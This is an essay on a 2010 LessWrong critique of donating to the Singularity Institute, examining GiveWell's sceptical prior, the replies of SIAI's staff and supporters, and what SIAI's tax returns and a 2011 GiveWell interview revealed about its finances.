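# The "Transparency and Accountability" objection to donating to the Singularity Institute

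## SIAI, GiveWell and the posts of August 2010

The "Transparency and Accountability" objection is an argument against donating to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A LessWrong user called multifoliaterose made the argument on the group blog in August 2010, in the last of four posts critical of SIAI. He took his standards from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that worked mostly on international aid and on American education and poverty programmes. GiveWell was known for telling donors not to take charities on trust, and nobody could yet measure the results of SIAI's work.

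### SIAI in 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded SIAI in 2000. On its website, which multifoliaterose quoted in *Other Existential Risks* (2010), SIAI predicted that humanity would probably create a powerful AI "in the coming decades". Its objectives were to ensure the development of friendly AI, to prevent unsafe AI from causing harm, and to encourage rational thought about the future of the species.

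SIAI used the term "Friendly AI" for a superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with human values. It worried that an AI able to improve its own design might soon surpass its makers, who could then no longer correct a mistake in its goals. The goals would therefore have to be right at the start and survive every later rewrite. In a February 2011 interview, SIAI staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), a founder of GiveWell, that one of their main research questions was how a system could keep rewriting its own program without changing its overall goal.

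SIAI considered unfriendly AI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose argued that a nuclear war or a collapse of resources could also qualify, even if it left survivors, if it permanently prevented a far better future. His reason was "astronomical waste", the loss of all the good lives that future could have held. On this view, even a slight reduction in the risk may be worth more than almost anything a charity can do for people now alive, so a donor who might otherwise pay for vaccines might consider funding AI research.

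Michael Vassar was president of SIAI and signed its 2011 strategic plan under that title. Yudkowsky was its chief researcher in practice, though Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his title as research fellow. SIAI's staff told Karnofsky that it had four full-time salaried employees and several fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, a monthly stipend. SIAI depended on donors. It spent about $500,000 a year, and the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 in the previous twelve months.

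Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as nutrition. The fellows worked on decision theory and on models of friendliness. Much of the senior staff's time went into writing, recruiting and reputation, and an outsider could not easily tell what a donation had paid for.

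Many of SIAI's supporters came from LessWrong, a site about human rationality whose core was Yudkowsky's essays, known to readers as the Sequences. Salamon began her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* in late 2009 by recalling that "15 Less Wrongers" had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara working on SIAI's projects. According to SIAI's staff, the donations that the fellows programme brought in had almost covered its cost by early 2011. Not every reader belonged to this circle. One regular, commenting on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, the first of multifoliaterose's posts, professed no interest in the Singularity or in Friendly AI and came for the mathematics. Still, a critic who posted on LessWrong could expect SIAI's staff, volunteers and donors to be reading.

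### GiveWell and its ratings

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, both former hedge-fund analysts, founded GiveWell in 2007. Donors at the time often judged a charity by the share of its budget spent on overheads. VillageReach (2009), announcing its top rating from GiveWell, found it "incredibly refreshing" to be asked about something other than overheads. GiveWell asked whether there was evidence that a charity's programmes worked, whether they were cost-effective, whether the charity could use more money productively, and whether it shared all this information openly.

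From July 2009 to November 2010, GiveWell gave every charity it examined between zero and three stars. Three stars meant a charity was strong on all the criteria. Two meant it was better than the vast majority but left substantial room for concern in some area. A charity could earn one star for a single unusual merit, such as exceptional transparency. Zero meant it showed no sign of meeting any criterion. Of the roughly 400 charities it had considered, GiveWell listed ten and gave four of them three stars.

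VillageReach, which worked on immunisation, came first, and the Stop Tuberculosis Partnership (Stop TB) came second. Stop TB gave governments grants of tuberculosis drugs and monitored how they carried out the World Health Organization's recommended treatment strategy. To explain its choice of Stop TB, GiveWell (2009) cited an independent estimate that standard tuberculosis control costs $150 to $750 per death averted, a figure that a sceptical donor could look up and dispute.

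GiveWell also published a page called "Mistakes", which multifoliaterose would later urge SIAI to imitate. The entries are specific and sometimes embarrassing. GiveWell describes how, in December 2007, its founders promoted it in blog comments without disclosing their connection to it, in some cases deliberately hiding who they were. It also describes the apology and the board's penalties. In an entry written in July 2010, GiveWell acknowledges a problem with the tone of its list of celebrated charities that it did not recommend. The list was worded as though GiveWell were confident that the charities did no good, when it only lacked the information to be confident that they did any good.

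Karnofsky had explained this thinking in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility*, a blog post of December 2007. He argued that even clever people can be wrong about where to give, and that publishing their reasoning lets others find the errors. Measurement lets them check that reasoning against facts. Shulman and Vassar both commented on the post, so SIAI's people had been reading GiveWell for years before anyone on LessWrong held it up to them as an example.

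### The sceptical prior

GiveWell needed a rule for charities it could find out very little about, and it stated that rule in Bayesian terms. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. New evidence should raise that probability only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one donor is initially 80% sure that a typical charity does what it promises, and another is only 10% sure. A handsome brochure shouldn't change either estimate, because a useless charity would print the same one. A careful trial whose result is nine times as likely from a working charity as from a failing one should raise the second donor's estimate from 10% to 50% and the first's from 80% to about 97%. Without a trial, their estimates stay the same, so the first donor gives and the second doesn't.

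In GiveWell's *A conflict of Bayesian priors?* (2009), Karnofsky placed GiveWell close to the second donor. Its default assumption was that a charity "is falling far short of what it promises donors" and very probably accomplishes little, or even does harm. He limited this claim to the areas GiveWell had studied most, international aid and equality of opportunity in the United States. He observed that many people start from the opposite assumption and were shocked that a charity could get "0 out of 3 stars" simply because so little information about it was available.

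Some readers of the post thought that GiveWell was conflating charities that hadn't shown they were effective with charities that were ineffective. Ian David Moss pointed out that "this charity has not demonstrated that it is doing effective work" is a statement of fact, and that "therefore I believe it isn't" adds an article of faith. Another reader wanted a separate category for charities with too little data. Karnofsky replied that the distinction made little difference to a casual donor choosing where to send a cheque, and that zero stars was the clearest way to advise them. This seems right as advice to such a donor, but the rating is misleading as a description of the charity. GiveWell came to something like that view within a year, when it dropped the stars because they gave people the wrong impression of its views.

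Two further exchanges under the post are relevant to an organisation like SIAI, although nobody mentioned it. Bill Biggs, who gave to the anti-corruption group Transparency International, objected that some good work is very hard to measure. Karnofsky would not lower his standards for such fields, because measurable results make it easier for charities to learn from mistakes and for donors to hold them to account. But he allowed that a field with less measurable results might offer a higher upside and so deserve more risk.

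He also agreed that GiveWell's approach was wrong for small or developing charities. Their funders often know the founders personally, and can sensibly back a venture that will probably fail if the potential success is large enough. But he still assumed by default that these charities, too, had a low probability of success. SIAI was hard to classify this way in 2010 because it had the size and ambitions of a start-up but was ten years old.

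### The four posts

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), multifoliaterose introduced himself as a graduate student in pure mathematics. He had only ever donated to VillageReach, and he shared GiveWell's sceptical prior. But he agreed with SIAI that reducing existential risk was important, and thought it ultimately mattered more than aid to poor countries. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted on 1 October 2010, he explained that he had spent the previous six months looking for somewhere to give that was more relevant to humanity's long-term future.

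The immediate prompt for multifoliaterose's posts came from another LessWrong user, XiXiDu, who had asked in a post whether to believe SIAI's claims at all, and who likened its mutually supporting estimates to "a castle in the air". The first of multifoliaterose's posts appeared during the Singularity Summit, SIAI's conference on the future of AI, which was scheduled for 14 and 15 August. The others followed on 17, 19 and 21 August.

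In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose argued that people who don't find a speaker credible tend to think less of the speaker's cause as well. Yudkowsky's grander statements about his own importance might therefore leave listeners less willing to think about existential risk than if they had never heard of him. Multifoliaterose even said that a donation to SIAI probably did the cause net harm. Shulman thought that SIAI's overall effect on the cause was positive, and multifoliaterose answered that even then donors should withhold their money until SIAI made its staff more careful. His evidence was the reaction of smart people he had met in graduate school, while one commenter reported having become interested in the subject only because of Yudkowsky's writing. Neither side had better evidence than personal anecdotes, and in a 2014 note multifoliaterose conceded that his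 picture of SIAI had been "somewhat unrepresentative".

In *Other Existential Risks* (17 August), multifoliaterose turned to SIAI's priorities. He wrote that showing AI deserved attention ahead of nuclear war, pandemics and other risks required a comparison of the expected effects of working on each, and that as far as he knew SIAI had published none. He granted that AI would deserve priority if superhuman AI was likely within "one to ten decades", as Yudkowsky had said, but he had seen no detailed argument for that timescale. Shulman sketched one in the comments. He argued that the time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as AI research had existed, that computing hardware was improving predictably, and that better brain imaging would probably help. This answer on timing was brief but substantive, and multifoliaterose thanked him for it, though the comparison with other risks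 was still missing.

In the third post, "The Importance of Self-Doubt" (19 August), multifoliaterose criticised Yudkowsky personally, suspecting him of an inflated belief in his own importance to human history. He softened the charge after a commenter pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky had openly doubted his own abilities. By October, he thought he had been wrong to get so personal before trying other ways of making his point.

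SIAI was slow to reply while its staff ran the Summit and then an academic workshop. One commenter on the first post said it was either "very ironic or very Machiavellian" to attack SIAI's public relations in the one week when everyone there was busy with a huge public relations effort. In *Reflections*, multifoliaterose listed the timing first among his mistakes. He explained that XiXiDu's post had influenced it more than the Summit had, but that he should have waited a week to give the staff a fair chance to respond.

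In the fourth post, "Transparency and Accountability", published on 21 August, multifoliaterose claimed that SIAI was not transparent or accountable enough to deserve donations. He wrote that donors who cared about existential risk would do better to put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for an organisation that was transparent and accountable enough. A donor to such a fund irrevocably gives money for charity now and chooses the recipients later.

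## The argument, its premises and the replies to them

Multifoliaterose had planned a longer series, but he found criticising people exhausting and cut it short. The fourth post consists largely of quotations, with his own argument running between them in a few sentences. He did not number his premises. In plainer words, and with the implicit steps filled in, they are:

1. People deceive themselves about their motives, especially in charity.
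2. Charities lack the feedback that markets give to businesses. A shop that serves its customers badly loses money, whereas a charity can fail the people it exists to help and still please the donors who pay for it.
3. Outside checks correct both problems, so charities should be transparent and accountable.
4. SIAI is not very transparent or accountable.
5. Donors should assume the worst about a charity that is neither.
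6. Donors worried about existential risk should therefore save their money in a donor-advised fund, for a future organisation that is transparent and accountable, instead of giving to SIAI now.

Multifoliaterose gave his worry about SIAI's public relations as a second reason for the conclusion. Most of the argument can be judged without settling whether SIAI really was opaque. In another LessWrong thread, he wrote that SIAI was no less accountable than the average charity, but that the average was very low and donors could raise it by insisting on more accountability.

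### What the quotations support

The idea that people misjudge their own motives came from the economist Robin Hanson, whose slogan GiveWell used as the title of *Charity isn't about helping* (2009). Hanson's example was the founder of the Rite Aid pharmacy chain, who had paid for hospital wings and lecture halls. Hanson called such gifts wasteful signals and thought the money would have done more good if spent on developing new products. GiveWell agreed that much of the non-profit sector looked like this, because donors prefer to give locally and foundations try to last forever. Neither makes sense for someone trying to help as much as possible.

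Nearly all of this evidence is about people who give money away. To apply it to SIAI, multifoliaterose needed a reason to distrust the people who spend donations, and he found one in a private message from Karnofsky about choosing a career. Karnofsky wrote that his biggest reason for avoiding a job with low accountability was that "you shouldn't trust yourself too much". At GiveWell he had deliberately made the consequences of performing badly worse for himself.

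Multifoliaterose also quoted a private message whose sender suspected that the movement around Yudkowsky was a scam. The sender said in the thread that he had not really meant it. Multifoliaterose himself denied that Yudkowsky was consciously deceiving anyone and suggested only that unconscious motives might have similar effects.

The step from self-deception to transparency relies on the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that "you must not fool yourself – and you are the easiest person to fool". Multifoliaterose reasoned that if other people are harder to fool, a charity that has to convince them is less likely to go wrong. This is plausible where outsiders can recognise mistakes. Many people can check a record of vaccine deliveries, but far fewer can tell whether research in decision theory is making progress.

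The point about markets came from another LessWrong user, Roko, who argued in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010) that markets pay people for producing what others want, and that charity has no comparable system for rewarding efficient producers. His main argument was that effective altruists suffer socially because their friends and partners resent the diverted time and money. But the passage that multifoliaterose borrowed fits SIAI well, because most of the people SIAI hoped to benefit had not been born and so could complain even less than the patients of a failing clinic.

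Outside checks also have drawbacks, some of which came up in a discussion under Roko's post. One commenter asked why Yudkowsky didn't work in a university, and imagined Einstein setting up a "Relativity Foundation" that spent ten years advertising a forthcoming theory without publishing rigorous results. Another replied that academics are rewarded for working on some important topics but not others. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relied on private donations partly so that its researchers didn't have to adapt their work to fashions in grant funding. An organisation that answers to outsiders will tend to do what those outsiders value, and in 2010 few academics put much value on work about superhuman AI. Under multifoliaterose's own post, another commenter noted that transparency costs money and asked how much he would donate to cover it.

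### Amodei's donation

Multifoliaterose took the advice to assume the worst from Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *My donation for 2009*, a guest post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei explained how he had decided where to give $10,000. He wrote that he took Murphy's Law very seriously and thought it best to regard complex undertakings as "going wrong by default". He considered the problem especially severe in charity because recipients have no direct way of telling donors whether a programme is working.

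Amodei was choosing between VillageReach and Stop TB. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant's death for about $545, which was within the range it gave for Stop TB. But Stop TB mainly treated adults, and Amodei considered an adult's death two or three times as bad as an infant's, so by his own values Stop TB was two or three times as cost-effective. However, he could follow VillageReach's vaccines almost all the way from delivery, through refrigerated storage, to measured vaccination rates. Stop TB handed its drugs to governments, and he could not see what happened after that, which left him "very suspicious" of its results.

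Even so, Amodei rated the two charities about equal at this stage, with perhaps a small edge to VillageReach. His suspicion had cancelled out only a two- to threefold advantage. The effect on other charities decided the matter. He regarded a donation as a vote on what the philanthropic sector should look like, and he wanted to reward careful execution.

Amodei's essay supports a discount whose size depends on what the donor can and can't see. He never told anyone to assume the worst; multifoliaterose presented that as his own interpretation of Amodei's point. A donor could reasonably discount SIAI more heavily than Amodei discounted Stop TB, which had inspections, external audits and data on cure rates.

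### Assuming the worst

Yudkowsky rejected this premise. He replied, "Assuming that much of the worst isn't rational", and added that it was "not the odds to bet at". A donor who doesn't know how good a charity is should weight each possibility by its probability, and the worst case is usually not the most likely. Yudkowsky challenged multifoliaterose to name the worst case, the odds at which he would bet on it, the amount he would stake, and a neutral party who could settle the bet by inspecting SIAI's finances.

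He was right about the logic, but the bet wouldn't have tested Multifoliaterose's fear that sincere people might be spending the money on work that achieved little. An inspector of SIAI's finances could have found missing money, but the accounts wouldn't have shown how much the work achieved.

Yudkowsky also complained that multifoliaterose had not said how much transparency would be enough, and predicted that he would demand slightly more than whatever SIAI had done. Multifoliaterose later acknowledged that the complaint was fair. But in making the prediction, Yudkowsky accused him of something he hadn't yet done, and this was poorly received. One monthly donor to SIAI wrote that Yudkowsky's comment had done more than anything else to persuade him to stop giving.

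In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, written that October, multifoliaterose said he had never meant the phrase literally, only as shorthand for assuming that things are considerably worse than they look. He said he should have written that giving to an opaque and unaccountable charity has "slight positive expected value", far less than giving to the best transparent and accountable ones.

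How much a donor should mark a charity down for failing to show results depends on how easily a good charity could have shown them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of every 100 charities are effective. In a field where results are easy to measure, 80% of the effective charities can publish good evidence, and so can 20% of the ineffective ones, because evidence is sometimes misleading. That leaves 4 effective and 64 ineffective charities without good evidence to publish. A donor should put the chance that any one of these charities is effective at 4 in 68, or about 6%.

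Now suppose that results are hard to measure, so only 10% of the effective charities and 5% of the ineffective ones can publish good evidence. That leaves 18 effective and 76 ineffective charities that don't publish any. The chance that one of these is effective is 18 in 94, or about 19%, which is close to the donor's initial estimate of 20%.

SIAI's field was much more like the second. In a comment that multifoliaterose quoted in *Reflections*, Yvain, a LessWrong contributor later better known as Scott Alexander, wrote that tuberculosis charities can count cases, but SIAI couldn't measure how much safer it had made the world, any more than the Manhattan Project could have reported its progress in "cities destroyed per year". So the lack of measured results should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of SIAI. But a charity in any field can publish things such as its accounts, its plans and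 its reasons for preferring one project to another. Silence about those is much more suspicious, and the objection is stronger when confined to them.

None of this made SIAI a good bet, since 19% is still low. But in a field like this, a donor's pessimism has to come almost entirely from the starting estimate. Multifoliaterose made this point in *Reflections*, where he wrote that GiveWell's sceptical prior was even better justified for existential risk than for aid. GiveWell had claimed it only for the areas it had studied most. To extend it, he relied on the LessWrong user prase, who had argued that a cause so distant and speculative offers "no fixed point" against which people can check their biases, so they may grossly overestimate its importance. That is a good reason to distrust SIAI's confidence in itself, but the critic has no fixed point either, so it is also a reason not to be very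 confident in a low estimate of SIAI.

The restated premise is much easier to defend than the original. But if giving to SIAI has slight positive value, the case for saving the money then depends on how likely a much better organisation is to appear and how much more good a donation to it would do. Multifoliaterose did not estimate either. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a dollar given to such an organisation would do ten times as much good as a dollar given to SIAI now. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the organisation appears, in time and in need of money, is more than one in ten.

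### VillageReach, FHI or a fund

The post did not originally recommend saving the money at all. In the first version, multifoliaterose wrote that VillageReach and Stop TB were better choices than SIAI, even for donors who took astronomical waste seriously. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at SIAI, called this "baffling" and went through the possibilities:

- If an extra donation to SIAI made extinction more likely, nobody should give to SIAI, but that was no argument for VillageReach. Donors would do better to "burn their cash".
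- If an extra donation to SIAI significantly reduced existential risk, VillageReach could hardly compete. It might reduce the risk slightly by saving poor people's lives or by making effective charity more prestigious, but these effects would be small in comparison.
- The recommendation made sense only if SIAI did some good, but less than VillageReach's small indirect effect. Shulman thought this very unlikely.

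He also listed better alternatives for such donors. They could support FHI, pay for GiveWell to examine existential risk, set up a donor-advised fund for the cause, or make their gifts to SIAI conditional on specific improvements in transparency. Multifoliaterose replied that these points were fair and replaced both aid charities in the post with the donor-advised fund.

Shulman's argument seems decisive against the first version as written. Multifoliaterose had an answer but didn't give it until October. He believed that supporting GiveWell's charities would strengthen a culture of effective philanthropy, and that this would meaningfully reduce existential risk in the long run. This belief, combined with his view that opaque charities do a little good, puts SIAI in the narrow range that Shulman had thought so unlikely. But Shulman had already considered the prestige of effective charity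 and judged its effect small, and multifoliaterose admitted that his reasoning was "highly non-obvious".

The edited post kept a passage that fits the old recommendation better than the new one. Near the end, multifoliaterose quoted GiveWell saying that the sector's failings were "no longer an excuse not to give", because GiveWell had found charities with strong evidence behind them. But he was now advising donors to hold on to their money because he knew of no such charity in the field they cared about.

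Several readers asked why Multifoliaterose hadn't considered FHI. Under the first of the four posts, the commenter orthonormal had suggested that anyone who wanted an academically respectable account of existential risk should fund FHI. Multifoliaterose answered in the August thread that he had looked into SIAI first simply because he had come across it first. FHI looked "highly credible" to him, but he doubted that extra donations would let it do more useful work. Another commenter had heard "through the grapevine" that FHI could use money for another researcher.

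The argument has a serious gap because it compares giving to SIAI with waiting, when an existing organisation that the author found credible might have been able to use the money immediately. A few enquiries might have settled whether it could, and he said he planned to investigate.

### Withholding money as an incentive

Multifoliaterose also hoped that withholding donations would change how charities behave. He had argued in the other thread that standards were low because donors didn't demand better, and that charities would improve if donors did. As evidence that this could work, he noted that GiveWell had directed about a million dollars to unusually accountable charities the year before. He also feared that donations to an unaccountable organisation might let it grow very large and crowd out more promising ones. His opponent asked why a new organisation should be any more accountable,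 and what evidence there was that SIAI or FHI was preventing one from emerging. Multifoliaterose had no evidence of crowding out, but he suggested that people put their money in donor-advised funds and announce what they were waiting for, which his opponent called "a remarkably good quality suggestion".

One commenter explained that such a fund also lets a donor build up several years' gifts and pay them out together, and that a charity has more reason to meet special requests, such as providing information, when the sum is large. The donor cannot take the money back, so the promise to give is credible. But an organisation will respond only if it knows what the donor wants and believes that the donor will pay once it has complied, which Yudkowsky doubted.

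Multifoliaterose partly answered that doubt by promising to give SIAI $2,000 in a year's time if GiveWell had by then given it two stars as a charity for donors interested in existential risk. He said he would urge GiveWell to evaluate such charities, and would keep the offer open if it had not evaluated SIAI by then. The pledge was specific, but it was less than half a per cent of what SIAI spent in a year, and GiveWell abolished its stars that November. A policy of withholding money would have needed many more donors, all asking for roughly the same things, to have much influence.

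Yvain thought improving charity was a noble aim, but that this was an excellent time to make an exception, since the destruction of the world by an unfriendly AI "would throw a wrench" into the plan. Multifoliaterose accepted that a donation could in principle do enough good to outweigh its effect on incentives, but was very sceptical that there was enough evidence of this in SIAI's case. By this point they disagreed mostly about how much good SIAI was likely to do with the money, which a lack of transparency made hard to judge.

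### What multifoliaterose took back

In *Reflections*, multifoliaterose listed eight mistakes he had made. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, attacked Yudkowsky personally, criticised without giving praise where it was due, and kept posting while he was upset. He had not shown his drafts to anyone at SIAI. He had also stated his very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving his reasons, failed to explain what he meant by transparency and accountability, and brought up aid charities without saying why.

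Most of these are mistakes of presentation, but his failure to share the drafts affected the substance. In long conversations afterwards, Shulman convinced him that he had "crucial misconceptions" about some of what SIAI did. He had not known about certain activities that he now thought valuable, and he had misread some of SIAI's policies as worse than they were. He didn't say which activities or policies, so his readers could not judge how much of his case they affected.

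He did not withdraw the demand for more transparency or the sceptical prior behind it. He was still not confident that Yudkowsky would succeed, but he narrowed that criticism, saying he had meant only the attempt to build a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer collaborators. He allowed that Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy might be doing significant good. He did not tell donors that they should now give to SIAI.

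In February 2014 he added a note to the top of "Transparency and Accountability". He wrote that he had miscommunicated by not explaining his thinking in enough detail, and that the post had negative connotations he had tried to avoid. He also wrote that SIAI, by then called MIRI, had "evolved substantially" and that his criticisms "don't apply to MIRI as presently constituted", but he did not say in the note that they had been wrong in 2010.

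## How open SIAI was, and what openness could show

Yvain thought the charge that SIAI was opaque had little support. In the post, multifoliaterose had asked SIAI for only one specific thing, a "Mistakes" page. Yvain liked the idea, but as far as he knew, GiveWell was about the only charity that had one. He had already argued, by comparison with the Manhattan Project, that SIAI need not measure its results. So he asked what else had given multifoliaterose the impression that SIAI was not transparent.

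Multifoliaterose answered in several comments that he did not know SIAI's yearly income or how it spent the money, and that he had not seen an adequate case for putting AI ahead of other existential risks. He also agreed with another commenter that SIAI had a problem "connecting to the world of professional science", which meant that few qualified outsiders were vouching for its work. An organisation can publish its accounts without explaining its priorities, and even if it does both, people may still be unable to judge the value of its research.

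### The accounts

SIAI's tax returns, called Form 990s, were public in August 2010. One commenter pointed out that they were on GuideStar, a database of American non-profits, though he thought the latest one there was for 2008. Anyone could read them after a free registration. The law requires these returns, so they are little evidence that SIAI was willing to be open, but multifoliaterose could have used them to learn roughly what SIAI had received in earlier years. Another reader had asked SIAI to describe its finances and leadership structure, and the commenter answered the question about leadership by linking to a page on it.

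Another commenter said that SIAI's website listed projects that needed money, broke down the funding for each, and let donors choose which to support, but the commenter could not find out what share of donations paid for Yudkowsky's own work. Choosing a project was also of limited use, because a gift reserved for one project frees other money for the rest. Someone who ran a small non-profit suggested a much higher standard. His organisation published its general ledger, the record of every transaction, online each year, and he said this took little effort.

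In the spring of 2011, the LessWrong user Brandon Reinhart copied the figures from SIAI's returns for 2002 to 2009 into a spreadsheet and compared them with what he had expected, for *SIAI – An Examination* (2011). He had no connection with SIAI and had never given it money, though he had just pledged to pay for someone to attend its rationality camp. He had expected, wrongly in each case, that SIAI and its Summit both lost money, that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, and that most of the income came from small donors.

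SIAI had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a year's spending. Most of the money came from a few large donors, three of whom gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. The officers' total pay had fallen for several years while the programmes grew. Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 was listed as $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had mistakenly included his first month's pay for 2010. The Summit made a surplus in 2010.

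Because the accounts were published, Reinhart could also check the returns for errors, and he found two. One was less than five dollars. The other was an opening balance for 2006 that was about $70,000 too low. He noticed that SIAI had reported about $72,000 of programme spending in 2005, and suspected that it had left this out of part of that year's return. The later balances were as he expected, so he concluded that no money was missing.

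Reinhart concluded that SIAI's finances were sound and its spending "highly efficient", and decided to give more than he had pledged. The tax returns support the first conclusion much better than the second, because judging efficiency requires some idea of what the work achieved. For that, he relied mainly on the growth of the programmes and the Summit's attendance and press coverage. He acknowledged that "Tax documents can only tell us so much" and asked SIAI to itemise its programme spending and report more often on what its researchers were doing. He also asked how donors could verify the value of its core research, but had no answer himself.

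### The reasoning

SIAI's people had published a great deal of their thinking. Multifoliaterose accepted that the Sequences showed that some of them were exceptionally able, which in his view set SIAI apart from most charities. But he found the comparison between AI and the other existential risks lacking, and SIAI's staff told him that more about it would appear in future blog posts.

In a reply in the August thread, SIAI summarized its case by saying that unfriendly AI was the largest known existential risk, and that a Friendly AI would take care of all the others, along with the goals of every other charity. This explains why SIAI wanted a Friendly AI, but it doesn't show that a donation to SIAI was the best way to reduce existential risk. That also depends on how likely SIAI was to succeed and how much a donation would improve its chances, neither of which SIAI estimated in the reply.

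Multifoliaterose also thought SIAI's staff were too quick to dismiss critics whose credibility they doubted, and that GiveWell engaged with criticism far more seriously. As evidence on the other side, he noted that Vassar had corresponded with him at length, that nobody had deleted his posts, and that Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, had thanked him privately for two of them.

Yudkowsky began his reply to the post by saying he had "difficulty taking this seriously" and that someone else could respond. In a later comment he wrote that he felt held to "a ridiculously high standard" and was being asked to solve public relations problems he had never signed up for. He had reason to complain, since nobody had told SIAI how much openness would be enough. But he had also given readers a poor impression of how SIAI handled criticism. A monthly donor who was put off by his first reply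 made clear that the tone was the problem.

One supporter said the tone mattered because they could not judge how effective SIAI was. When assessing fields they knew little about, they relied on how well experts responded to criticism. Their faith in SIAI rested almost entirely on their impression of its members, and Yudkowsky's recent replies had weakened that faith. Another reader said the later comment had raised their confidence in SIAI more than anything else they had read recently. Both were judging SIAI's work by its chief researcher's manner, which is weak evidence of the work's quality.

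### Results and the two-star pledge

One commenter accused multifoliaterose of collecting the strongest arguments against SIAI and ignoring its visible work. SIAI had published a list of its achievements in 2009, and videos of the Summit were online. The milestones Reinhart listed for that year included the founding of LessWrong, the completion of the Sequences, and four papers presented at two conferences on computing and philosophy. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the papers, including one on arms control and rapidly self-improving AI.

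These were good evidence that the staff were working, and they slightly weaken the complaint about professional science, although two philosophy conferences were a modest connection to the researchers who were building AI. Whether any of this made extinction less likely was a separate question, which multifoliaterose made explicit by pledging $2,000 conditional on a two-star rating from GiveWell.

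The pledge originally had a second condition, that Yudkowsky apologise for and qualify some statements about the importance of funding SIAI. XiXiDu had posted these statements in quotation marks, but they were summaries of remarks in videos, which multifoliaterose had not been able to watch. In one of the videos, Yudkowsky had predicted that funding on the scale of a billion dollars would be counterproductive. Multifoliaterose apologised for spreading a misinterpretation and dropped the condition.

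SIAI's reply was presumably written by a member of staff other than Vassar, Salamon or Yudkowsky, since the writer used "we" for SIAI but mentioned those three by name. The writer said that Vassar and Salamon were already corresponding with Karnofsky about an evaluation, and that if SIAI only needed to be more transparent and produce more clear outputs, a good rating would be just a matter of time. But GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively, the writer said, adding, "For that matter, neither do we, at least not directly."

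The writer asked whether multifoliaterose would consider other criteria if GiveWell decided not to endorse such charities. He said he would, and that he had long thought GiveWell overemphasized demonstrated impact and might be missing some of the best opportunities. This was a considerable concession, because he had made his own gift conditional on GiveWell's rating. Neither proposed other criteria, so SIAI still didn't know what it would have to show him.

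### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky had other criteria in mind when he interviewed Murray the following February. According to Karnofsky's notes, he wanted to see "impressive" achievements, such as patents, publications and commercially viable inventions. He did not ask SIAI to measure how much safer it had made the world. He didn't think SIAI's mission strictly required these achievements, but he reasoned that people with the rare insight and ability it called for should also be able to do things that outsiders would recognise as difficult. Trying to do so would make SIAI answerable to something other than its own intuitions.

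SIAI agreed that it needed journal publications and more prestigious affiliations, and said it was working on both. It was less sure about patents and commercial products, because publishing knowledge useful for building general AI might help someone build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless alternatives, but SIAI disagreed. Its worry was serious, but it made it hard for donors to tell an organisation hiding dangerous discoveries from one that had made no discoveries.

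Karnofsky also rejected the argument that SIAI deserved support even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this Pascal's mugging, in which a vast payoff is supposed to justify acting on a claim however tiny or unfounded its probability. SIAI's side agreed and said it did not use the argument, although others might do so on its behalf.

The notes gave donors a clearer picture of SIAI's finances than they had in August. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Together these made up roughly four-fifths of SIAI's annual spending. Over the previous year SIAI had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000, at least a third of it from Thiel. These were rough figures. Willey later gave SIAI's exact gross receipts for 2009, which were $631,794.

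SIAI's most awkward answer for its fundraisers concerned room for more funding, GiveWell's term for whether extra donations would let a charity do more useful work. SIAI did not have "immediate plans for more funding". It mentioned a possible upgrade to its living and working space, and Vassar's proposed panel of experts, which might not be part of SIAI. A project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once the groundwork and the team were ready. Karnofsky took this to mean SIAI was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

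Around the end of 2011, SIAI's Louie Helm objected to readers' use of the notes. He called it "a complete lie" to describe the conversation as an interview with SIAI, because Murray ran a student programme and knew nothing about SIAI's funding needs. He also believed that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself and that none of SIAI's leaders had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar for someone appropriate to meet, and that Vassar had arranged for him to meet Murray. He said he had also incorporated corrections to the notes from both Vassar and Willey. He offered to discuss SIAI's funding needs again and publish the new notes. Helm thanked him and said he had not known these details.

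Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, made a more careful objection. He thought Murray's answers had represented SIAI's positions poorly and were out of date, since SIAI had published a strategic plan and a list of what it would do with new donations. He may well have been right about the answers. But SIAI's president had chosen Murray for the interview and had a chance to correct the notes, so a donor reading them in 2011 could reasonably treat them as SIAI's account of itself. If the answer about funding was wrong, SIAI had prepared badly for a question that any charity evaluator was likely to ask.

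### The theft

SIAI disclosed in its 2009 tax return that it had lost $118,803 to theft, which it described as "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor". The sum was nearly a fifth of its gross receipts for the year. Vassar had already written to supporters in December 2009 that SIAI had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, and that he could say little while legal action was pending. A local crime report about an arrest that month put the loss at $51,000, so the theft was apparently larger than SIAI first thought.

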